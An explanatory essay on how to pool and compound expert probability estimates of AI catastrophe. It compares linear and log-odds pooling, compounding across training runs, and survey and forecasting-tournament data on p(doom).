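# Combining expert probabilities of AI catastrophe that span orders of magnitude, and compounding them across training runs

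## The problem and the quantities involved

Researchers, forecasters and company executives often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, which many of them call p(doom). Some use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control over society. Their estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed several for Axios. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability at 99.99%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI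 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a factor of 250.

People who have to act on such estimates, such as officials drafting a licensing rule or foundations deciding what to fund, usually have a few of them, which may differ by factors of thousands. They need one number, or a defensible reason for not giving one.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recounts joining the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute without knowing how worried to be. He also relays a calculation in favour of the institute's work: if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved (the change in probability times the number of people alive) would exceed eight million. This assumes that the probability is at least 0.1% to begin with. Eliminating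 the risk entirely would save only about 800,000 lives in expectation if the true probability is 0.01%, but about 800 million if it is 10%. So the starting probability matters a good deal, even to someone who is sure that the danger is real.

Some writers also defend refusing to give a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that nobody has measured anything from which to calculate p(doom), and that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what the estimates are for and points out that even an accurate forecast can be useless. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer, for example, once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether mainframes would supply it. Lohn takes a milder view, arguing that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities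 but should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

If Shendruk is right, every method of combining the estimates is equally worthless, but Lohn's argument is only an objection to stopping at a single figure. An official who declines to combine the estimates still has to decide whether to sign the licensing rule.

### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability p has odds p/(1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. For rare events, the odds nearly equal the probability, so 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Near certainty, the odds are much larger than the probability. Going from 90% to 99% raises the probability by a tenth of its value but multiplies the odds by eleven, from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1.

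Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base ten, one unit of log odds is a factor of ten in the odds, and a factor of ten is what people mean by an order of magnitude. (Many texts use natural logarithms instead, which multiplies every value by about 2.3 and leaves the results of averaging unchanged.)

| Probability | As a fraction | Odds | Log odds (base ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
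| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | −6.00 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | −5.00 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 25% | 1 in 4 | 1 to 3 | −0.48 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 in 10 | 9 to 1 | +0.95 |

On the ordinary scale, 0.1% and 0.01% are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart, and 0.01% and 0.001% are closer still. On the log-odds scale, each pair is almost exactly one unit apart. The log-odds scale has no end points, so it can't represent a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. It is also symmetrical, so 10% and 90% are equally far from zero, and switching from the probability of catastrophe to the probability of survival only changes the sign.

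Both scales are useful. Expected losses are proportional to probability, so a rise from 40% to 50% adds far more expected deaths than a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. Evidence, however, multiplies odds. An observation that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not would move a person who started at 0.01% to about 0.1%, and a person who started at 10% to about 53%. Both people's log odds (base 10) rise by one unit.

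### Three averages and a panel of five

The arithmetic mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by how many there are. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product, where n is how many there are, so three numbers take a cube root. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives the same answer. The median is the middle number when they are sorted. For 2, 4 and 27, the arithmetic mean is 11, the geometric mean is 6 and the median is 4.

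The three averages respond differently to extreme values. Multiplying the 27 by eight, to 216, raises the arithmetic mean from 11 to 74 but only doubles the geometric mean, from 6 to 12. Dividing the 2 by 1,000 instead barely changes the arithmetic mean, which falls from 11 to 10.3, but cuts the geometric mean tenfold, from 6 to 0.6. The median stays at 4 in both cases. Very large values therefore change the arithmetic mean a lot and very small ones hardly change it, while the geometric mean responds to ratios in both directions.

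Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe tend to cluster at the low end, with a long tail of higher values, so the choice of average noticeably changes the result. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% and the arithmetic mean was 16.2%.

If five experts answer the same question about an AI catastrophe with 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the highest answer is 5,000 times the lowest. Averaging the five probabilities, a method known as the linear pool, gives about 12%. Averaging the five log odds and converting the result back into a probability, known as the log-odds pool, gives about 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this second method is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

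The two calculations use the same expert estimates, but one answer is twelve times the other. Whether that difference matters depends on the decision. A regulator who would halt a project at any risk above 0.5% would halt it under either rule, but if the limit is 5%, the choice of average determines whether the project is halted.

### Pooling and compounding

Combining probabilities can mean either pooling or compounding. Pooling turns several opinions about one event into a single probability. Clemen and Winkler (1999) wrote that risk analysts consult more than one expert simply to obtain as much information as possible. Compounding gives the probability that a danger people face repeatedly will strike at least once.

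Whether to average two probabilities or compound them depends on what they describe. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses 0.3 and 0.8 as an example. If these are the answers under two equally likely interpretations of a question, only one of which is correct, the combined probability is their average, 0.55. If they are the probabilities of two independent events, the probability that at least one occurs is 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.86. The average can never exceed the larger of the two probabilities, and the probability of at least one event can never fall below it. Averaging the probabilities of separate dangers therefore gives too low a result, and compounding different opinions about the same danger gives too high a result.

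A training run is the long computation by which a developer produces an AI model. The hazard of a run is the probability of catastrophe in that run, given that none has happened yet. For dangers that build up with time, the hazard can be defined per month or per year instead. Compounding the hazards of a series of runs gives the cumulative probability, which is the probability of at least one catastrophe over the whole series.

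If each of ten runs has a hazard of 1%, the chance of getting through one run is 99%, and the chance of getting through all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. The cumulative probability is therefore about 9.6%. In general, for n runs with the same hazard h, it is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If the hazards differ, it is 1 minus the product of the chances of surviving each run. Adding the hazards gives 10%, which is close enough here, but addition fails for larger hazards. Ten runs at 20% would add up to 200%, while the correct figure is about 89%.

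An estimate that covers a whole decade is already a cumulative probability. Treating a 10% risk for the decade as the hazard of a single run and compounding it over ten runs wrongly gives 65%.

### What a range can mean

In September 2026 one such estimate reached a very large audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. His statement sets a lower bound but no upper bound, so it is consistent with both 11% and 90%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that people inside a lab may use a figure of 10% to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety warning serious enough to ground an aircraft.

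The figure also changed in Shendruk's article, which warns readers against such numbers. The article first turns "more than 10%" into "one in ten" and then moves the deadline to 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. The new deadline is the more serious error because it more than doubles the implied yearly risk. A 10% risk over ten years corresponds to a steady hazard of about 1% a year, and a 10% risk over roughly four years to about 2.6% a year. Hubinger did not describe a steady hazard, however. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger, in the same post, called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about rapid advances and self-improvement. A low hazard today is compatible with a cumulative probability above 10% if the hazard rises.

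If Hubinger's figure had come with a range, readers would still have needed to know what kind of range it was. A range often describes disagreement between experts, as the panel's 0.01% to 50% does. Each member may be quite sure of a single answer, and the width of the range shows only that the answers differ.

A range can also express one expert's own uncertainty. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, based on those faces, is 1/3. But the true chance is 1/6 if the hidden faces are all blank and 4/6 if they all have stars. The observer can therefore report a range from 1/6 to 4/6, and seeing the hidden faces would reduce that range to a single value.

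Kauk's study shows that the two kinds of range are separate. It asked 241 large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) for a best estimate of the probability of extinction and a 90% confidence interval. The middle 90% of the best estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, which measures disagreement between the models. The intervals measure each model's own stated uncertainty. Best estimates varied less among models released from early March 2026 onward than among older ones, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.4 percentage points against 5.5. Stated uncertainty moved the other way, as the upper ends of the intervals tended to be higher for newer models.

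Close agreement among the models' answers therefore does not necessarily indicate confidence or provide much evidence. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the 241 systems learned from the same published polls, their answers provide less evidence than 241 independent judgments would.

Finally, a range may describe real variation in hazard between training runs. A run that produces a far more capable model than another, or takes place at a company that tests less carefully, will have a higher hazard. Even an observer who knew the hazard of every run exactly would report a range.

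Suppose ten training runs lie ahead, and the probability of catastrophe in each is either 0% or 20%, with both values equally likely. If the probability is drawn independently for each run, the cumulative probability of catastrophe is about 65%. If the same unknown probability applies to all ten runs, the cumulative figure is about 45%, because there is a 50% chance that none of the runs carries any risk. If 0% and 20% are instead two experts' estimates, nobody has yet shown that the experts are equally likely to be right, and anyone using the estimates has to decide how to pool them before compounding the risk across runs.

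## Checking the forecasts before combining them

An average of probabilities is meaningful only if they all describe the same event. Five experts who answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% may disagree about AI, but perhaps one meant extinction by 2030 and another a loss of human control at any time. Before combining the answers, an analyst should check that they share an event, a deadline, a set of assumptions and a unit. The analyst should also check whether the answers come from separate sources and whether any zeros are small numbers rounded down. A mistake on one of these points can change the result as much as the choice between the linear pool and the log-odds pool.

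### How widely the forecasts differ

Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Over four stages, participants wrote out their reasons and refined their forecasts in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments.

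Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. This method rewards knowing other people's opinions, and participants who know them well may or may not be more accurate about AI.

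Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported these median forecasts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

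The medians don't show most of the disagreement. In the tournament's raw data, the highest superforecaster estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. For superforecasters and experts together, the middle 90% of nonzero answers runs from about 0.0001% to 37%.

The experts disagreed even more about the near future. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. One possible reason is that people who think in percentages see little difference between 0.001% and 0.0000001%, although the two are four units apart in base-10 log odds.

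The largest body of expert answers comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The organisers surveyed 2,778 researchers using several versions of a question about extinction (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Most writers quote the version about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is the source of the 5% median and 16.2% mean given earlier. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to this version ranged from 0% to 70%.

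### The same event

The definition made a large difference in the tournament's forecasts. The superforecasters thought AI was almost six times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to cause extinction by 2100, and a hundred times as likely by 2030. An analyst who mixes forecasts of catastrophe with forecasts of extinction will see a large disagreement even if the forecasters agree on both questions.

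Disempowerment is harder to define than a death toll. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but they had different events in mind. One put extinction alone below 10%. Another would not have counted a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

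Lower thresholds for harm produce much higher probabilities. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The highest of these medians is 62 times the lowest, although all three are for harm from AI by 2050.

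Definitions also change when one writer repeats another's figure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. Their "catastrophic" category covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability of such an outcome from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this as a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough damage to "kill millions". Few readers of the article would guess that a financial loss alone could meet the survey's definition.

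Suppose the panel member who said 50% had been thinking of an event that kills 50 people, and would give only 1% for one that kills a tenth of humanity. Correcting that answer lowers the linear pool from 12% to 2.4% and the log-odds pool from 1% to 0.4%. If the regulator whose limit is 0.5% used the log-odds pool, it would now let the project go ahead.

A mistake in the lowest answer has a different effect. If the member who said 0.01% was thinking of literal extinction, and would give 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity, correcting the answer raises the linear pool only from 12.2% to 12.4%, but raises the log-odds pool from 1% to 2.5%. So an analyst who uses the linear pool should check the highest answers most carefully, while one who uses the log-odds pool needs to check both the highest and the lowest.

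### The same horizon and the same conditions

The question that the 1,321 researchers answered had no deadline. Some may have thought about this century and others about all of future history, so their 5% can't simply be averaged with forecasts for 2100.

Converting a forecast from one deadline to another by assuming a constant annual risk can be misleading. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 corresponds to about 0.005% a year from 2023, which would give about 0.04% by the end of 2030. Their own median for 2030 was 0.0001%, some 400 times lower, evidently because they expected most of the danger to come later. It is safer to ask each expert about the date that matters for the decision.

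The date of each forecast matters too. Tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If their forecasts are combined with ones made in 2026, the differences will reflect both disagreement between people and four years of news.

Many forecasts also depend on assumptions about AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as deeply) had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% on that assumption, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without it. The corresponding medians for experts were 6% and 2%. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with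 slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

Experts' probabilities also depend on which policies they assume. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for two sets of answers, one assuming business as usual and one assuming the world adopts practical safety measures. The experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, but for only five with the safety measures.

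Forecasts with different assumptions can still be combined if each expert also says how likely the assumptions are, since the expert's overall probability can't be calculated without this. For example, an expert who gives catastrophe a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, has an overall probability of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

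Kestin and Soares reused the researchers' question at a public lecture at Harvard, adding the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the lecture, the median answer among 89 people was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. We can't attribute the whole difference to the added assumption, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

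### The same unit and the same wording

An answer of 0.1% could mean 0.1% per training run, per year or per century. If the expert meant 0.1% a year, the cumulative probability from 2023 to 2100 is 1 − 0.999⁷⁸, or about 7.5%. That is about 75 times the probability if the expert meant 0.1% for the whole period.

A cumulative probability P over n years is equivalent to a constant yearly hazard of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The same formula gives a hazard per run, but only if the number of future runs is known. A 10% cumulative risk is about 1% per run over ten runs and about 0.1% per run over a hundred. Experts who expect different numbers of runs can therefore give the same probability of catastrophe this century but differ tenfold on the risk from the next run.

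A figure given as a percentage may not be a probability. In an early report on its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute presented some answers as the panellists' probabilities of outcomes, when the panellists had been predicting what share of the panel would choose each outcome. It corrected the report after readers objected. If 30% of a panel thinks an outcome is the most likely one, that doesn't mean any panellist gives it a probability of 30%.

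The way a survey asks for a probability can change the median answer by more than five orders of magnitude. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million), then asked for a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

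The follow-up changed the format and supplied examples at the same time, so it can't show which change lowered the answers. It also covered only the public. Experts who had thought about the question before would probably shift less, but a shift much smaller than the public's factor of 750,000 could still be large. Until someone runs the same test on experts, an analyst shouldn't mix answers in percentages with answers in "1-in-X" form.

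Morris, in a post with the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that people usually ignore very small chances but tend to exaggerate them when asked to think about them. Some advocates of precaution conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. The institute wants to test whether good forecasters can tell the two apart, for instance in simulated worlds where the true probability is known.

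### Independent sources

Averaging forecasts works partly because people's errors cancel out, but the errors they share remain. If every forecaster's error has the same variance (a measure of its typical size) and every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. That equivalent number of independent forecasts never exceeds 1/ρ, however many forecasters are added.

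Kauk's 241 language models, which may well have learned from the same published polls, are an extreme case. Their median answer to the AI researchers' question was 10%, and their answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers' did. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.5, the 241 answers would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and at 0.1 to fewer than ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring the errors would require knowing the true probability.

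Counting each model as a separate expert would let the models outweigh the panel of five. Adding 241 answers of 10% raises the log-odds pool from 1% to 9.6%, while adding the models as a single sixth member raises it only to 1.5%. Pooling within each cluster of related sources first, and then across clusters, keeps the largest cluster from dominating the result just because of its size.

Human experts share sources too. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. This can correct misunderstandings, but it means the final answers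 are no longer independent.

However, discussion doesn't always reduce disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that after four months of argument in the tournament, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

How organisers choose participants can also determine the average. For a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, because they disagreed. This is a sensible way to study an argument, but an average over all 22 would mainly reflect the decision to invite equal numbers from each side. Inviting 15 sceptics and 7 concerned people would have produced a different average.

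It would help to know which forecasters deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

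Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views of the long-term risks. The short-term record therefore gives little reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk more or less weight than the other group's, although the misses on AI are a good reason to ask for new forecasts.

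Reciprocal scores are also hard to use as weights. The five AI experts who scored best gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts, so weighting by score would greatly lower the estimate. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together. A high score may partly reflect how well someone knows the other participants.

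### Rounded answers and zeros

Rounding matters most for very small probabilities. In the Harvard survey, the lowest available answer was "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares coded as 2.5%. This did little harm with an audience whose median was around 50%. But on the panel of five, the same coding would turn 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% all into 2.5%, and 10% into 12.5%. The linear pool would rise only from 12% to 14%, while the log-odds pool would rise from 1% to 7%.

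Seven of the 163 tournament participants who gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 answered exactly zero, and six of those seven were superforecasters. In the survey of AI researchers, the 5th percentile of answers was 0%, so at least about one researcher in twenty gave zero or a number that rounds to it. A few of these people may believe that extinction is impossible, but others probably meant that the probability was too small to bother with.

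For the linear pool the distinction hardly matters, but a single zero drags the log-odds pool all the way to zero, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity. Analysts therefore often drop zeros or replace them with a small number. If the panel's lowest member had answered 0% instead of 0.01%, these would be the results:

| What the analyst does with the zero | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
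|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 12.2% | 0% |
| Replaces it with one in a quadrillion | 12.2% | 0.006% |
| Replaces it with 0.0001% | 12.2% | 0.4% |
| Replaces it with 0.01% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Drops the expert | 15.3% | 3.2% |

Dropping the expert removes the most sceptical member of the panel and triples the log-odds pool, so it is not a neutral choice. Replacing the zero with a small positive probability lets the analyst choose the answer, since one in a quadrillion and 0.01% are both defensible readings of "practically zero" and the results differ by a factor of more than 150.

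When an expert gives a probability of zero, the best remedy is to ask them whether the risk is above or below a familiar small chance, such as one in a million. If that isn't possible, the analyst can treat the zero as "less than the smallest number this person would have written down". Someone who gave every other answer in whole percentages probably meant less than 0.5%, while someone who wrote 0.0001% elsewhere meant something far smaller. The analyst should then calculate the combined probability using several values below that limit and publish all the results.

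## Averaging the probabilities

Once an analyst has checked that the forecasts describe the same event, the simplest way to combine them is the linear pool. In its general form, it gives each of n experts a weight. No weight is below zero, and the weights add up to 1. If the experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and their weights are w₁ to wₙ, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, this is the ordinary average. For the panel of five, it is (0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50)/5, or 12.2%.

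The member who said 50% contributes 10 of those 12.2 percentage points, and the member who said 10% contributes another 2. The other three contribute about 0.2 between them, so only changes to the high forecasts move the result much:

| Change to the panel | Linear pool |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2% |
| 0.01% becomes one in a billion | 12.2% |
| 10% becomes 5% | 11.2% |
| 50% becomes 25% | 7.2% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 20.2% |

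One in a billion is 100,000 times smaller than 0.01%, but the substitution lowers the average by only 0.002 percentage points.

### If one expert is right

Mennen gives the main argument for averaging in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Suppose exactly one of the five experts has a sound model that uses all the available information, the other four add nothing useful, and the analyst has no idea which expert is which. Each expert then has a 1/5 chance of being the one to trust. The probability of catastrophe is 50% if that is the expert who said 50%, 10% if it is the expert who said 10%, and so on. The overall probability is the sum of the five forecasts, each multiplied by the chance that its expert is the one to trust. This sum is the linear pool, and those chances are its weights.

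The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so anyone who rejects the 12.2% has to reject one of the assumptions.

One assumption behind averaging is that a single expert has all the relevant evidence, but several experts may each hold part of it. Mennen gives an example in which two experts both start at 50%, collect independent evidence and end at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, so the combined evidence favours it by 9 to 1, and the right answer is 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Averaging gives 25% in both cases.

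Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe a starker case. A coin will land twice, and two people agree beforehand on the probabilities of the four possible sequences. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Together, their observations establish that the sequence is heads–tails. But the average of their updated probabilities gives heads–tails only 1/3, and gives 1/3 each to heads–heads and tails–tails, which their combined evidence rules out.

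Averaging works better when the experts have seen separate samples of the same thing. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another sees 30 in a different 100 tosses of it, the average of their forecasts for the next toss is about 50%, which is also the frequency in all 200 tosses. Nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes, so this defence of averaging doesn't apply here.

An analyst who thinks there is a 20% chance that none of the five is right also needs a probability of catastrophe for that case. If that probability is 1%, the overall figure falls to 10%, and if it is 30%, the overall figure rises to 15.8%.

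The assumption of equal weights matters more. If the member who said 50% gets a weight of 1/10 instead of 1/5, and the others share the rest equally, the pooled probability falls to 7.5%. With a weight of 1/100, it falls to 3.2%. Equal weighting is itself a judgment that the most worried member is exactly as likely to be right as each of the others.

### What the forecasts reveal about the forecasters

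Mennen's argument also requires that the analyst still can't tell who is right after seeing the numbers. A commenter on the essay gave a counterexample. Nine out of ten people say a random lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment, but anybody who knows how lotteries work will ignore the tenth person.

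Another commenter replied that the context should determine the weights, and gave an example with the same numbers but the opposite conclusion, that the outlier should be believed. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine look only at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10.

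The linear pool can fit both cases if the analyst changes the weights. But the answer then depends on the weights, and the formula doesn't help the analyst choose them. On AI risk, the analyst would want to know whether the member who said 50% has evidence that the others haven't seen, or whether the others have examined the same argument and found a mistake in it. In the forecasting tournament, both sides spent months reading each other's reasons, so ignorance of those reasons probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement.

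Experts' answers to other questions can help in setting their weights. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine two professors who give probabilities of 85% and 90% that Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey. Equal weights seem reasonable until the second professor turns out to be certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, though the paper concedes that someone with this belief might be unusually well informed about where he lives. An analyst pooling forecasts of AI catastrophe could likewise ask each expert several questions with known answers, and set the weights before seeing the forecasts to avoid choosing ones that produce a welcome result.

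How extreme a forecast is may also indicate how much evidence the expert has seen. Another commenter simulated experts who start at 50% and watch the same stream of evidence, but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to end up with the most extreme probabilities, so extreme forecasts deserve extra weight. In the simulation, averaging the probabilities did worse than averaging the log odds.

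However, which forecast counts as extreme depends on the starting point. Mennen describes two experts predicting 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The 10% is the surprising claim, because nobody would make it without special knowledge of the coin. Likewise, someone who starts from the rarity of extinctions will think the 50% forecast needs the most evidence, while someone who starts from complete ignorance, at 50%, will think the 0.01% forecast does.

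### The floor set by the highest forecast

An equally weighted linear pool of n forecasts can't fall below the highest forecast divided by n, because none of the other forecasts can be less than zero. If one person on a panel of five says 50%, the pool is at least 10%, even if the other four say 0%. The panel would need more than 50 people for that minimum to fall below 1%.

Averaging gives worried experts more influence than sceptical ones. Suppose a regulator halts any project whose pooled risk is 5% or more. On a panel of five, any member who says 25% or more can stop the project alone, but no member can force it to go ahead, because the lowest possible answer is zero.

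Mennen considers it an advantage that a single unreliable source can't move the average of a large group very far. That is true in percentage points, but if 99 experts say 0.01% and one says 50%, the average is 0.51%, about 51 times the other 99 experts' estimate. Whether this is a fault depends on the chance that the dissenter is right. If that chance is 1 in 100, 0.51% is the correct probability, and the agreement of the other 99 is no reason to lower it further.

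### Adding up different kinds of catastrophe

The linear pool has one property that makes it especially convenient for totals. Mennen illustrates it with three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen:

| | A | B | C | Total | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
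| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Log-odds pool of each column | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% | 67.5% |

With the linear pool, the pooled probabilities of A and B add up to the pooled probability of "A or B". With the log-odds pool, they add up to 65%, but pooling the experts' probabilities for "A or B" directly gives 67.5%.

The gap can be much larger when the probabilities are small. Suppose two experts each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and divide it by cause, counting only the first catastrophe so that the causes exclude each other. One gives 9.9% to loss of control and 0.1% to an engineered pandemic, and the other gives the reverse. The linear pool is 5% for each cause and 10% in total. The log-odds pool is about 1% for each cause, so an agency that pooled each cause this way and added the results would get 2.1%, almost five times lower than the total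 both experts gave.

One commenter suggested rescaling the log-odds results so that they add up to 100%, which turns each 32.5% in the table into 33.3%. Mennen objects that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

McConway proved in 1981 that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pool (a weighted average of the forecasts) is the only pooling rule that gives the same result whether categories are merged before or after pooling.

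A drawback of averaging is that the result depends on whether the analyst averages the forecasts before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose the panel sees evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Updating the pooled 12.2% raises it to 58%. If each member updates first and the analyst then averages the new forecasts with the old equal weights, the result is only 31%. If one expert is right, 58% is correct, because the evidence also makes it more likely that the right expert is one of those who gave high forecasts, so the weights should no longer be equal.

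*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that, apart from adopting a single expert's view, which isn't really pooling, no formula can both add up correctly and give the same result whether updating happens before or after pooling. It also reports that several statisticians replied that a pooled forecast is nobody's personal belief and so needn't behave like one. This reply is little help to a regulator, who has to act on the pooled figure as if it were a belief.

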